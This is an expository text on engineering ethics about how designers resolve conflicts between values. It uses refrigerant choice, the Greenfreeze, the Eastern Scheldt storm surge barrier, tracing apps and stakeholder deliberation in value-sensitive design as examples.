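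McLinden and Didion chose refrigerants in much this way. They left part of their triangle blank and regarded the compounds in that part as acceptable. Van de Poel notes that they implicitly set three thresholds by drawing the boundaries of this area. A coolant had to be non-toxic, be non-flammable, and contain at least one hydrogen atom so that it would not stay in the atmosphere too long. CFC 12 has no hydrogen, and HFC 152a and isobutane are flammable. Of the coolants van de Poel compares, only HFC 134a met all three thresholds.

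McLinden and Didion took the requirements on toxicity and flammability from ASHRAE's safety code, whose 1978 version did not allow flammable coolants in household equipment. Van de Poel thinks engineers often regard such requirements as a matter for regulators and standards bodies. That spares them from setting thresholds arbitrarily, but they may also stop asking whether the thresholds are right.

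The environmental threshold was the most questionable of the three, because a compound can contain hydrogen and still cause considerable warming. HFC 134a has a global warming potential of 1,300. Europe has banned refrigerants with a potential of 150 or more from new household refrigerators since 2015, according to *Choosing eco-friendly refrigerants for appliances*, published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. If McLinden and Didion had used that limit in 1987 and kept their other two thresholds, no coolant in the table would have passed.

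The chemical industry had its own reasons to favor HFC 134a. It was fairly expensive, and companies could patent parts of the production process, whereas they could expect to earn little from ordinary hydrocarbons. Most people in the field also believed the market was too small for more than one successor to CFC 12. By the time refrigerator makers and governments took an interest, chemical companies such as Du Pont had already put much of their research into HFC 134a, and the others followed. So the thresholds were only part of the reason for the choice, but they made the choice look purely technical.

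Satisficing can go wrong in several ways. Designers have to reject a new coolant that falls just short of the safety threshold, even if it causes far less warming than HFC 134a. They may also stop searching too early. HFC 134a was good enough by the standards of 1987, so engineers who accepted those standards had little reason to look for something better.

Thresholds can depend on what is convenient. Governments usually consider costs when they write safety standards, and Van de Poel and Royakkers warn that designers may lower a threshold until some feasible design passes. Experts can also change a threshold for good reasons. Under ASHRAE's existing rule, a coolant belongs in the less toxic class A if its exposure limit for workers is at least 400 parts per million. *Proposed Addendum aa to Standard 34-2022, Designation and Safety Classification of Refrigerants* (2024) would lower that figure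 to 150 and add tests for acute toxicity. A coolant with a limit of 200 could therefore move from class B to class A without becoming any less toxic.

Van de Poel prefers thresholds based on moral obligations, because designers can then be confident of excluding unacceptable designs. Several designs will often meet these thresholds, and satisficing gives no reason to prefer one of them. If no design meets them, the designers have to lower a threshold, invent a new design that does, or give up the product.

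### Greenpeace and the flammable refrigerator

Environmental groups and some independent researchers objected to HFC 134a because they thought the industry had not looked enough at alternatives and had accepted too much warming in order to avoid flammable coolants. They also denied that a flammable coolant necessarily makes a refrigerator unsafe.

According to Greenpeace, chemical companies complained that it criticised without offering solutions. Its German staff assembled a team of engineers, who had a working prototype within a few months. According to the Open University's *Greenfreeze*, the coolant was a mixture of the hydrocarbons propane and isobutane. Greenpeace then persuaded Foron, a refrigerator maker in the former East Germany, to develop the product. In August 1992 the two collected more than 50,000 orders for the "Greenfreeze", and within months the main German manufacturers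 had switched to isobutane. German certification authorities approved the Greenfreeze as safe in December. Later studies suggested that such refrigerators were at least as energy-efficient as those with HFC 134a.

Van de Poel treats this as a respecification of safety. The requirement changes from a non-flammable coolant to a low explosion risk for the whole refrigerator, which engineers could achieve even with a flammable coolant.

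A rough calculation shows why. Isobutane burns once it makes up about 1.8 per cent of the air. Suppose a refrigerator contains 50 grams of it, or about 21 litres of gas at room temperature. If all of this leaks into a kitchen of 20 cubic metres and mixes evenly, it makes up 0.1 per cent of the air, far too little to burn. But if it leaks into a closed cabinet of 300 litres, it makes up 7 per cent, and a spark from a switch could ignite it. Engineers can therefore lower the risk by using little coolant, preventing leaks into the cabinet and keeping electrical contacts out of it. An engineer who looks only at the coolant would miss these measures.

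After the product appeared, ASHRAE rewrote its code in 1994 to allow up to three kilograms of flammable coolant in household equipment in certain cases. That is a generous amount, since three kilograms of isobutane would make up about 6 per cent of the air in the same kitchen. The weight limit alone could not guarantee a low explosion risk, so much depended on the other conditions and on how manufacturers built the machines. They seem to have built them well enough for hydrocarbon coolants to spread. Öko-Institut's *Fact Sheet Refrigerants and Foam-blowing Agents* dates the use of hydrocarbons in European refrigerators from 1994, and Greenpeace's *F-gases are climate culprits* counts more than 800 million Greenfreeze refrigerators worldwide.

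The conflict between flammability and warming persists in other equipment. *NIST quest for climate-friendly refrigerants* (2017), a news release from the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, describes new work by McLinden and four colleagues. Thirty years after the triangle, McLinden was asking how safety codes should change so that people can use flammable refrigerants safely. He also suggested mixing a flammable fluid with a non-flammable one that causes more warming. The mixture could be non-flammable and cause moderate warming. This would be a direct trade-off rather than a respecification.

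### Does respecification weaken the value?

Designers who use respecification need no common scale or thresholds. They ask what a value means, why it matters and whether another adequate specification would avoid the conflict. Sometimes they find none, and even when they find one, several designs may still be acceptable. Like satisficing, the method therefore does not satisfy collective rationality.

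The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 1998 that avoiding a moral dilemma is not always desirable. This matters for respecification because designers may remove a conflict by requiring less. If a manufacturer specified safety as a clear fire warning on the door, safety would no longer conflict with sustainability, but most of the safety would be lost. The danger is greatest when designers want a particular result, as they usually do when they respecify a value during a conflict.

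Van de Poel accepts that respecifying a value can weaken it, but replies that it need not. In his 2024 overview, he allows only specifications that are adequate and still respect the underlying values. The warning on the door fails this test, because a refrigerator can carry the warning and still explode.

The refrigerator is a good but imperfect example for his side. People care about preventing explosions and fires in their kitchens, and the coolant's flammability matters only because it can cause them. The new specification states that aim directly and leaves engineers free to choose the means. But a low risk of explosion is still higher than the risk from a coolant that cannot burn. The change partly reflected a better understanding of safety, but it may also have sacrificed a little safety for a large gain in sustainability. If so, the designers should defend that sacrifice as a trade-off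 and not hide it in a definition.

The adequacy test does not detect this, because a strict and a lenient specification can both pass. Approval by an outside body gives some protection. The Greenfreeze had such approval, but it came four months after the orders, when a refusal would have embarrassed many people.

In the harder case of the seat belt, van de Poel and Royakkers distinguish two ideas of freedom. Freedom can mean the absence of any constraint, in which case even the warning signal reduces it. It can also be a precondition for making one's own considered choices, which brings some responsibility with it. On this second idea, a signal that reminds forgetful drivers about the belt may help them do what they would choose on reflection. Van de Poel and Royakkers suggest that even an automatic belt might be compatible with freedom, if drivers freely choose it or endorse the law that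 requires it.

Strictly speaking, the change from one idea of freedom to the other is a new conceptualisation, and a new specification follows from it. Van de Poel and Royakkers defend the change by arguing that hardly anyone wants a life without constraints or commitments, so the absence of constraint cannot be what makes freedom worth having. The argument is persuasive for the warning signal but much weaker for the automatic belt. A driver can consider this one constraint and reject it without wanting a life free of all constraints. The automatic belt reduces that driver's freedom on either idea. It may still be justified because it saves lives, but in that case safety has outweighed freedom rather than been reconciled with it.

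| Method | What designers need | How it deals with Arrow's theorem | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | A price for every value | Avoids it by using money as a common ratio scale | The result depends on how people set the prices and the discount rate |
| Direct trade-offs | Interval scales and a rate of exchange | Avoids it through unit commensurability | Scores can be arbitrary, and some trades are taboo |
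| Maximin | An order that runs across the values | Avoids it through level commensurability | A tiny loss on the weakest value outweighs any gain elsewhere |
| Satisficing | A threshold for every value | Gives up collective rationality | A near miss on one value excludes a much better design |
| Respecification | Another adequate specification | Gives up collective rationality | The new specification may ask for less |

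## Moral overload and innovation as a way out

The methods compared so far help designers choose among the options they have. But every option may break some moral obligation, and then even the best method can only find the least bad one. Van den Hoven, van de Poel and their Delft colleague Gert-Jan Lokhorst argue that engineers should respond by creating an option that did not exist before. Their paper *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (2012), which PDH Academy's *Florida Engineers Laws and Rules Course 2013 to 2015* (2014) reprints, presents this as a duty. The argument has five steps:

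1. People sometimes have several moral obligations and cannot meet them all.
2. Whatever they then choose, at least one obligation remains unmet, even if they chose rightly.
3. This remainder gives them a second-order duty to change their circumstances so that they can meet all their obligations.
4. New technology can make it possible to meet obligations together that people previously could not.
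5. Engineers therefore have a duty to develop such technology, and when they succeed, the result is moral progress.

### From guilt to a duty to innovate

The economist Timur Kuran named the situation in step 1 *moral overload* in 1998. It closely resembles Williams's moral dilemma, except that Williams described a choice between two actions, while Kuran allows any number of options and values.

Some philosophers deny that such situations exist, because "ought" implies "can" and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Van den Hoven and colleagues answer that this principle rules out only obligations to do what is logically impossible. An obligation can still exceed what a person can afford or what current tools allow. In their example, a parent feels obliged to attend the new neighbours' house-warming party and also to look after a baby, and no babysitter is available. In ancient Greece the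 parent would have had to neglect one obligation, but today a baby monitor lets the parent meet both.

This answer shows that obligations can conflict without contradiction, but not that they actually do. One could say the Greek parent was excused from the party and had nothing to regret. Step 1 is more convincing when more is at stake. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two patients who need it may be right to treat either, but the other patient still has a claim to treatment.

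Philosophers call what is left over the *moral residue*. Van den Hoven and colleagues use the term for both the unmet obligation and the guilt or regret that comes with it. Besides Williams, they draw on Bas van Fraassen and Ruth Marcus, who also took such conflicts to be real. Marcus supplied step 3 in 1980, when she proposed that people ought to act so that, whenever they have two obligations, they can meet both. This is a goal to work towards, so it applies even to people who cannot fully achieve it.

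Guilt may motivate people to follow Marcus's principle, but it is a poor justification for it, since a pill could also remove guilt. The unmet obligation is a better justification, because if the second patient had a real claim, the hospital has a reason to stock two doses next time.

Van den Hoven and colleagues also give a shorter version of the principle: people ought to act so that they can do whatever they ought to do. The two versions are equivalent in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation. If someone ought to do x and ought to do y, then by a rule of this logic they ought to do both. The shorter version then requires that they can do both, as Marcus's version does. Marcus's version implies the shorter one because x and y can be the same action. But Williams rejected the rule that combines two obligations into one. Without that rule, a parent who could do each thing separately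 but not both would satisfy the shorter version, so anyone who agrees with Williams needs Marcus's original.

Kuran listed several other ways people relieve overload. They make up for falling short by doing more than they must the next time, or they arrange their lives to avoid hard choices. They also rationalise. Someone who likes the comfort of a car but worries about pollution may decide that the train is more comfortable because one can read on it. People may also revise their values. Hansson, who argued against weakening a value to escape a dilemma, thought that putting the agent's peace of mind first was "tantamount to an abdication of morality". Innovation, which Kuran did not list, avoids this objection because it changes the circumstances and leaves the obligations as demanding as before.

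However, Marcus's duty does not automatically become a duty to innovate. People can also follow it by not making two promises they cannot both keep, and the hospital only needs to order more of an existing drug. In the formal version of the argument, the duty to develop a technology follows only if people cannot meet the obligation without it. Such cases are probably rarer than the conclusion suggests.

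### An empty set and how to fill it

In Kuran's definition, each value has a threshold, the minimum an option must reach. The *moral opportunity set* contains every feasible option that reaches all the thresholds, and moral overload occurs when this set is empty.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to put cameras in its streets. It scores each option from 0 to 10 on security and on privacy, and it is obliged to choose one that scores at least 6 on both.

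| Option | Security | Privacy | In the moral opportunity set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras everywhere | 9 | 2 | No |
| Cameras in a few places | 5 | 5 | No |
| No cameras | 3 | 9 | No |
| Smart cameras (new) | 7 | 7 | Yes |

The set is empty until somebody invents smart cameras, which film the street but restrict who can see personal data. A less successful invention that scored 6 on security and 5 on privacy would still leave the set empty, but would come closer than any option the city had before.

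Van den Hoven and colleagues think smart cameras, one of the examples in their 2012 paper, let a society have both security and privacy. That depends on whether the restrictions on the cameras hold and on how much crime the cameras prevent. They are more careful about precision weapons, which are supposed to destroy a military target and spare civilians. They use these weapons only to illustrate how military planners reason, and leave open whether the weapons work as intended. They also credit the German Green Party with pressing the country in the 1960s to reconcile growth with care for the environment. The party was not founded until 1980, so the date is wrong, though the pressure may still have encouraged German environmental technology later.

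### The Eastern Scheldt

Van de Poel's main example of innovation easing a value conflict is the storm surge barrier in the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary in the Dutch province of Zeeland. On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm drove the North Sea over the dykes of the south-western Netherlands. According to Steenepoorte's *The storm surge barrier in the Eastern Scheldt*, a history published by the public works agency Rijkswaterstaat, 1,835 people drowned and some 72,000 had to leave their homes.

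A government committee proposed closing the sea inlets in the area and raising the other defences, to reduce the risk of flooding to once in 4,000 years. Parliament approved the plan in 1958. The engineers left the Eastern Scheldt, which they considered the hardest inlet to close, until last.

A dam would have stopped the tides and turned the salt water fresh. The seawater plants and animals would have disappeared, along with the oyster and mussel farms. Environmentalists and fishermen opposed the dam from the late 1960s. One alternative was to leave the estuary open and raise the 150 kilometres of dykes around it. In June 1972, students of engineering, architecture and landscape architecture at Delft and Wageningen published another plan, worked out as a study assignment. They wanted a barrier that would normally let the water through and close only when a flood threatened.

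The government adopted the idea in 1974, although work on the dam had already started and contracts had to be cancelled. Construction lasted from 1976 to 1986. Builders placed 65 concrete piers in the tidal channels and hung 62 steel gates between them. Operators lower the gates when they expect the water to rise more than three metres above normal sea level, which happens about once a year, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Eastern Scheldt Barrier*. Steenepoorte puts the cost of the work in the Eastern Scheldt at 7 billion guilders (about 3.2 billion euros), more than half of the 12 billion spent on the whole Delta project.

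The moral opportunity set may not have been empty before the students' proposal. The government required any solution to both keep the people of Zeeland safe and preserve the original environment. Steenepoorte writes that higher dykes would also have met this requirement, but that the plan "was not accepted", and gives no reason. Van de Poel thinks higher dykes would have been the best option for nature but probably the least safe, though people disputed this at the time. If higher dykes would have been safe enough, the barrier eased a value conflict but did not end a moral dilemma.

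The barrier has also harmed the estuary. Even with the gates open, the difference between high and low tide is only about three-quarters of what it was. Storms still wash sand off the tidal flats into the channels, but the weaker currents no longer carry enough of it back. The Dutch call this *zandhonger*, or sand hunger. *Verminderd getij* (2008), an official brochure, reports that the tidal landscape was disappearing fast, although the government had chosen the barrier largely to preserve it.

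By 2013, about 1,100 hectares of tidal flats had been permanently submerged since the Delta works, and the flats had lost an average of 25 centimetres in height. Engineers expected the remaining area to shrink from about 11,200 hectares in 2010 to 7,300 in 2060, and attributed about 30 per cent of this loss to sea-level rise. Experts had predicted the erosion when the government chose the barrier, but Rijkswaterstaat later found that the harm would appear much sooner than expected.

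The loss matters because wading birds feed on the flats and seals rest there. In 2019 Rijkswaterstaat therefore spread 1.1 million cubic metres of sand over 211 hectares of one large flat, the Roggenplaat, according to its report *Zandsuppleties voor natuur op de Roggenplaat (Oosterschelde)*. After five years of monitoring, the agency expects birds to keep feeding there for the foreseeable future, according to *Nature recovers after Roggenplaat elevation* (2026). The project is a success, but it covers only one flat, and the erosion continues.

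Sand hunger also affects safety, because lower flats in front of the dykes let waves strike them harder. Staatscourant (2015), the Dutch government gazette, describes sand hunger as a threat to long-term flood protection. The rising sea will also force operators to close the gates more often, and each closure interrupts the tide. Rijkswaterstaat's *Effecten van Zeespiegelstijging en Zandhonger op de Oosterschelde* examines how rarely and briefly they can close the gates without endangering people. So operating the barrier has revived the conflict between safety and ecology. According to *Decision alternatives for the safety of the Eastern Scheldt*, a government commission concluded in 2008 that the barrier could not operate safely once the sea had risen by more than a metre.

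A dam would have destroyed the tidal estuary, so the students' idea was still a large improvement on the original plan. But it gave the Netherlands a compromise that needs constant upkeep and may not last.

### When is an innovation moral progress?

Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that many innovations are not moral progress. They claim moral progress only for innovations that improve on every relevant value. The barrier does not meet this condition. It is safer than the open estuary of 1953 but worse for the tidal flats. It is also much better for nature than a dam but, in van de Poel's ranking, less safe. Smart cameras do not meet the condition either if the city had no cameras before, because privacy falls from 9 to 7.

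Yet the smart cameras fill the moral opportunity set. An innovation can do this without improving every value, because each value only has to meet its threshold. It can also improve every value a little and still leave the set empty. Filling the set fits the argument from Marcus better than improving every value does, though it may seem a weaker achievement. Her principle requires people to make their obligations compatible, not to maximise anything. However, if filling the set counts as progress, designers can claim progress by setting the thresholds low.

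Both tests require designers to know which values are relevant, and an innovation can make new values relevant. Nuclear power emits little greenhouse gas, but its waste will remain dangerous for thousands of years, so its designers also have to consider justice between generations. Farmers in many Western countries came to grow more grain per hectare but less per unit of energy, a loss that someone judging the new methods by land use alone would have missed.

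Prenatal diagnosis raises a harder problem because it creates a new dilemma. Parents who learn that their child will probably have a certain disease may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, a decision earlier parents did not face because they could not know. Van den Hoven and colleagues wonder whether developing such a technology is compatible with Marcus's principle. If it is not, the principle counts against giving people information merely because it may be hard to act on. Many parents would rather know, so avoiding dilemmas cannot be the only aim.

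### The charge of technological fix

In 1966 the physicist Alvin Weinberg wrote about what critics now call the *technological fix*, a technical solution to a social problem. The danger is that engineers solve only the part of a problem that suits their methods. World hunger, for example, may depend less on how much food farmers can grow than on how societies distribute food, income and land, which better seeds do little to change.

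Van den Hoven and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that a technological fix is not always inadequate, and that innovation still brings moral progress when it serves every relevant value better. The reply works for hunger if fair distribution is on the list of values, because higher yields alone would then not count as progress. But engineers whose task is to raise yields may never think to include it.

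The charge has little force against the Eastern Scheldt barrier, since the sea is a physical threat and any solution had to involve engineering. It has more force against smart cameras, because a team that sets out to reconcile cameras with privacy has already assumed that security should come from cameras, and will not compare them with better street lighting or more police officers on foot. Van den Hoven's broad idea of design partly answers the charge, because it includes laws and institutions. The 2012 paper also recognises institutional innovation, though it concentrates on technology.

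### Does relieving moral struggle have a cost?

If guilt over unmet obligations drives innovation, successful innovation might remove the motive for further progress. In *What Do We Have to Lose?*, Frank (2019) examines a general version of this worry. She imagines a "moral Shangri-La" in which drugs, devices and well-designed surroundings lead people to do the right thing with little effort. One pill helps them imagine each of an earthquake's thousands of victims as an individual.

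Frank considers four ways struggle might contribute to moral progress. It may make people reflect on their habits, push them to act, lead them to new moral ideas and keep them from becoming complacent. Nurses, for example, suffer moral distress when they know what a patient needs but hospital rules or lack of time prevent them from providing it. Some become whistleblowers as a result, though distress is also associated with burnout.

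Frank concludes that progress does not depend on struggle. People who accept a principle in one case may notice that it applies to another, as she thinks happened when the recognition of gay rights drew attention to the rights of transgender people. Technology that handles routine moral decisions could also leave people with more energy for difficult ones. But she assumes that the technologies get morality right. If they can get it wrong, struggle has a further use, because someone troubled by a decision may discover that the device's advice is wrong.

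This worry mainly concerns technologies that steer people's behaviour, such as the car that won't start until the seat belt is fastened. The storm surge barrier changes what people can do but does not make moral decisions for them. Sand hunger also suggests that engineers who solve one moral problem will still face others.

### False dilemmas in the pandemic

Van den Hoven returned to moral overload during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people presented policy as a choice between health and privacy or between health and the economy. Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, call these *false dilemmas* because nobody had shown that the two options were the only ones. They add that earlier decisions may create a real dilemma. For instance, a government that has cut its health budget is more likely to face tragic choices in a pandemic.

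Apps for tracing infections illustrate the search for a third option. Some early apps collected data about people's contacts in a central database, which criminals could break into and officials could misuse. A group of developers proposed a decentralised system instead, and Apple and Google built a similar one into their phones. Each phone broadcasts random identifiers that change over time and records those of other phones nearby, so the system does not need to track anyone's location. If a user tests positive, a server publishes that user's identifiers without receiving the person's identity. Every phone that has recorded one of them warns its owner.

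This was much better for privacy than a central database, but Ishmaev and colleagues list several remaining problems. Bluetooth, the short-range radio signal the phones use, measures distance poorly. Shops that already scan for such signals might be able to identify users. Apple and Google can also change the system through software updates, which gives the two companies a great deal of power over public health.

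It was also unclear in mid-2020 how well tracing apps worked. Early results from Switzerland were encouraging, but nearly 40 per cent of Icelanders had used a tracing app with negligible effect. An app that protects privacy but does not slow the virus fails the threshold for health, so the moral opportunity set could still have been empty. Ishmaev and colleagues therefore warn against treating any app as a "silver bullet" and insist on testing, protective equipment and tracing by human staff. They recommend looking for third options, but they take the danger of a technological fix more seriously than the 2012 paper did.

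### Van de Poel's combined procedure

Van de Poel makes innovation the middle step of a procedure for conflicts between moral values:

1. *Satisfice on moral obligations.* The designers exclude every option that falls below a minimum set by a moral obligation. They should use only clear and uncontroversial obligations, and not borrow thresholds from laws or company policies that may themselves be morally doubtful.
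2. *Innovate.* The designers look for new options. If the moral opportunity set is empty, they need one that fills it. If it is not, they may still find something better than what they have.
3. *Choose.* What the designers do now depends on how many options the set contains.

| Moral opportunity set | What the designers do |
|---|---|
| Empty | Ask whether to make the product at all, or respecify a value if this does not unacceptably weaken an obligation |
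| One option | Choose it |
| Several options | Compare them, preferably by direct trade-offs |

Van de Poel prefers direct trade-offs at the end because the remaining options all meet the moral minimums, so trading one value against another will usually not break an obligation. Direct trade-offs also avoid the drawbacks of cost-benefit analysis and maximin.

For the second step, he borrows two terms from value-sensitive design. A *value dam* is a technical feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose because of their values, and a *value flow* is one that various stakeholders support because of theirs. In the Eastern Scheldt, complete closure was a value dam for environmentalists, and leaving the estuary without any barrier was one for Rijkswaterstaat. A barrier that could open and close was a value flow, because it served both safety and ecology. Identifying value dams and flows would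 have guided the engineers' search for a solution, but they would still have had to come up with the movable barrier themselves.

The procedure would also have required the Dutch government to explain why it rejected higher dykes. If the dykes were not safe enough, they failed the first step. If they were, the government had two acceptable options and had to weigh a possible gain in safety against losing some of the tide, and perhaps against the cost.

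The first step is the hardest, because people often disagree about the minimums. If the designers use only uncontroversial obligations, they may rule out very few options and leave most of the conflict for the final choice. Van de Poel also assumes a single designer who takes the moral point of view, and concedes that this may be unrealistic. In Zeeland, the environmentalists and Rijkswaterstaat each ruled out an option that the other was willing to accept, and no designer could have settled their dispute alone.

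## When stakeholders disagree: negotiation, deliberation and the question of authority

In Zeeland, safety and ecology favoured different designs, and the environmentalists and Rijkswaterstaat also disagreed about how much each value should count. Van de Poel distinguishes these two conflicts because they may need different remedies. An engineer may remove a conflict between safety and ecology by specifying safety differently, but other people can reject that specification.

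### Four kinds of disagreement

Stakeholders can disagree about whether a value is relevant to a design, how important it is compared with other values, which conception of it is best, and how to specify it. Van de Poel illustrates the first two kinds of disagreement with the lightweight car, and the example extends easily to the other two.

| They disagree about | One adviser | The other adviser |
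|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Emissions are a matter for fuel taxes, not for car designers | Designers share responsibility for what their cars emit |
| Relative importance | Side airbags are worth an extra 30 kilograms | They are not |
| Conception | A sustainable car emits little | A sustainable car also leaves enough raw materials for later generations |
| Specification | Low emissions require a weight of at most 400 kilograms | Low emissions require a limit per kilometre that includes making the car |

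Van de Poel does not say which remedy suits which kind of disagreement, but some pairings seem natural. Engineers can investigate the dispute about specification, for example by calculating whether a carbon-fibre body saves more energy on the road than it takes to make. The advisers might settle the dispute about importance by compromising on the midpoint, 15 kilograms. The dispute about whether sustainability is relevant has no midpoint, so they have to argue about what designers are responsible for.

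Disagreements about conception are easy to miss, because both advisers would agree that the car must be sustainable. Bos-de Vos (2020), in *A framework for designing for divergent values*, warns that collaborators may believe they share a goal while pursuing different things. The conflict then stays hidden until something changes, such as a design requirement or who is on the team. The advisers might discover theirs only when someone proposes a body that is light but hard to recycle. A court and the company that sells it software for scoring defendants could discover in the same way that they mean different things by transparency.

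### Value dams and flows

In *Value tensions in design* (2007), Jessica Miller, Batya Friedman and Gavin Jancke looked for a design that everyone could accept for groupware, software that people use to work together. A large software organisation wanted a shared store of code and knowledge about it. Showing who contributed what lets helpful programmers build a reputation, but it can also embarrass someone who asked a naive question. The team therefore had to balance reputation against privacy and anonymity.

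The groupware team used value dams and flows, the method that van de Poel borrowed for his combined procedure. Designers first remove every option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to, then favour those that a good share find appealing. The team applied the method to both the system's technical features and the organisation's policy on using it. This gave them more options, since a rule about who may look at a record can sometimes resolve an objection that would otherwise rule out the feature.

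Designers who use the method have usually counted strong objections from about 7 to 10 per cent of stakeholders as a dam. This is a rule of thumb, and how to choose a suitable figure is still an open question. The choice can decide whether a feature is kept. If 5 of 60 programmers (8.3 per cent) strongly object to showing names next to questions, the feature is dropped at a threshold of 7 per cent but kept at 10. The test for a flow, "a good share", is even vaguer.

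The low threshold protects minorities, because in a vote the other 55 programmers could overrule the five. Other teams have used the method where a few people had a lot to lose. Tamara Denning and colleagues (2010) studied ways of securing implanted heart devices and used the method to rule out those that patients found objectionable. Alexei Czeskis and colleagues (2010), who studied phone software meant to keep teenagers safe, used it to work out which data about them should not be collected or passed to their parents.

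But with a threshold of 7 per cent, as many as fourteen groups could each block a different design, which may leave no design to choose. A group that makes up 4 per cent of the stakeholders cannot block any design, however badly it would affect them. The method also measures how strongly people object, but not why. If 8 per cent of a town's residents strongly object to a housing scheme because it would bring in people of another race, their objection counts as a dam just as a patient's does.

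### What a deal can leave out

When every design faces strong opposition from some stakeholders, the stakeholders may have to negotiate. In *Responsible Innovation in Energy Projects*, Correljé, Cuppen and colleagues describe economists' case for negotiation, which goes back to a 1960 paper by Ronald Coase. If it is clear who holds which rights, a company whose gas store endangers its neighbours can pay them to accept the risk or make the store safer. Either way, the company has to take the harm into account. Coase explained that this works fully only if everyone is rational and well informed and negotiating costs nothing. These conditions are far from met when a company has to bargain with every household in a town.

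Van de Poel objects to relying on negotiation because some stakeholders are less visible or less powerful than others, and future generations cannot take part at all. A compromise may therefore satisfy the most powerful parties and still be morally unacceptable.

Suppose a company could build a gas storage facility near either of two villages. The richer village wants ten million euros to accept the risk. The poorer one needs money to repair its school roof and accepts one million, so the company builds there. Everyone who signed the deal prefers it to no deal, but the poorer villagers bear the risk because they are poor, and their grandchildren will still bear it after the money is spent.

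One remedy is to apply van de Poel's moral minimums before the negotiation starts, so that the parties can bargain only over designs that are already acceptable. This would prevent the worst deals, as long as the powerful parties do not also set the minimums. Practitioners of value-sensitive design also advise teams to declare at the start which values a project will support. Junior staff may have little control over a system and good reason not to contradict their managers, but they are in a better position to insist on privacy if the team has already committed to it.

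### Agreement without shared reasons

People exchange concessions when they negotiate, whereas in deliberation they exchange reasons and may change their minds. Van de Poel hopes that deliberation can lead to what the political philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens with different religions and moral outlooks support the same basic political principles, each from within their own outlook. Van de Poel suggests that stakeholders may likewise agree on design requirements without fully agreeing on which values are relevant, how important they are or what they mean.

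People may have different reasons for supporting a requirement that a smart meter send the supplier only one total every two months. One person may support it because they think privacy means secrecy. Another may think privacy means control, and support it as long as households can choose otherwise. A third may care little about privacy but believe that companies should not gain the power over customers that more detailed data would give them. They do not have to agree on what privacy is before the engineers can start work.

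The supplier may agree too, because storing fewer readings is cheaper. Rawls would not have counted this agreement as part of the consensus. He distinguished an overlapping consensus, which people support on moral grounds, from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is convenient. Once storage becomes cheap, the supplier has no reason to stick to two-monthly totals. Designers therefore need to know why each party agreed.

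Even a sincere consensus on requirements covers only the cases that people had in mind. If a new meter could detect gas leaks but needed hourly readings, the three people who agreed on two-monthly totals might well disagree about it. If they had skipped the argument about values to save time, they would then have to have it.

### Redesigning rules and conversations

Correljé and colleagues think that designers who look only at the technology miss much of what people are arguing about. They discuss three Dutch energy projects. In Barendrecht, the government and Shell planned to store carbon dioxide in a depleted gas field under the town. Residents revolted, apparently both because of the risk and because nobody had seriously considered their concerns, and all such projects on Dutch land stopped, at least temporarily. In Bergen, residents, local authorities and environmental groups went to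 court to stop an underground gas store, and lost. In Boxtel, residents successfully challenged a permit to drill for shale gas, with the support of Rabobank, a large Dutch bank with a data centre nearby.

Governments and energy companies tend to conclude from such cases that the public is ill-informed or selfish. The philosopher Sabine Roeser calls this the "technocratic pitfall". A company in this position responds to protests with more facts about safety. But residents may be more worried about whether the procedure is fair, or about who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Facts about safety don't address either concern, and can make people angrier. Roeser also describes a "populist pitfall", which is to do whatever the local community wants and so neglect everyone else with a stake in the energy supply.

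Correljé and colleagues therefore propose designing the technology together with the institutions around it (such as laws, contracts and customs) and the way stakeholders deal with one another. They apply van de Poel's values hierarchy to institutions as well as to machines. For example, the value could be procedural justice, and the norm could be that residents have a real influence on where a gas store goes. A requirement could then be that the company consults them while at least two sites are still under consideration, which an inspector could check as easily as a technical requirement.

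The researchers would first use the hierarchy to analyse which values the existing technology and rules contain. They would then ask which values are missing from each, and whether the stakeholders' meetings and consultations let everyone express their values. They would have to repeat the exercise, because people form and revise their values during a project as they learn what the developer intends and how it treats them. They would also have to examine the developer's expectations of the public, because a developer that expects people to be ignorant and fearful will probably organise the kind of information evening that annoys them.

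This is a useful extension, since no change to the equipment in Barendrecht would have given the residents a hearing. But a better procedure will not remove every conflict. In the Welsh seaside town of Llandudno, people who felt more attached to the place were more opposed to a planned offshore wind farm, which they thought would "fence in the bay". Even after a fair hearing, they could still have had to look at the turbines. The case is also evidence against the claim by Correljé and colleagues that people mostly share abstract values and argue about how to specify them. The dispute there seems to have been at least partly about how much the beauty of the bay mattered compared with clean energy.

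Correljé and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is theoretical and needs testing. For example, they do not know whether people would accept an unwelcome installation in return for better institutions. They also recommend the framework partly because it could avoid the expense of managing public controversy. A company could adopt it for that reason alone and learn how to get a project accepted without asking whether the project should go ahead.

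### Which values deserve weight?

Design, negotiation and deliberation all draw on what stakeholders happen to value. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value-sensitive design has no method for deciding which of these values deserve weight. In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) report her argument that the approach cannot tell genuine moral values from the "mere preferences, wishes, and whims" of the people involved. She also argued that it risks the naturalistic fallacy, which is to infer what people ought to value from what they do value, and that it gives no clear method for identifying the stakeholders in the first place.

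*Value-sensitive design and global digital health* notes that some authors have listed morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. A designer might have good reason to make room for both. But if they are on the same list as informed consent, the designer needs a reason to give consent priority, and a survey does not provide one.

In 2012 Alan Borning, who had helped develop value-sensitive design, and Michael Muller raised a different objection. Friedman and her colleagues had cited psychological and anthropological data to argue that people everywhere hold certain values, and that this could guide design. Borning and Muller thought the method did not need to take a position on whether universal values exist. They also complained that its practitioners often wrote in a "disembodied voice", as if nobody in particular had made the moral judgements, and so claimed more authority and impartiality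 than they had.

This criticism had some effect. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) traces how Friedman's group moved from a vague openness to universal values, to claiming that some values are universal, and finally to offering no definitive answer. Some teams now describe their own backgrounds in their papers, so readers can judge what the team might have overlooked. Daisy Yoo and colleagues, who worked in Rwanda with recorded interviews from the genocide tribunal, reported that the project had begun at American and Canadian universities and described its Rwandan members' experience of counselling survivors and perpetrators.

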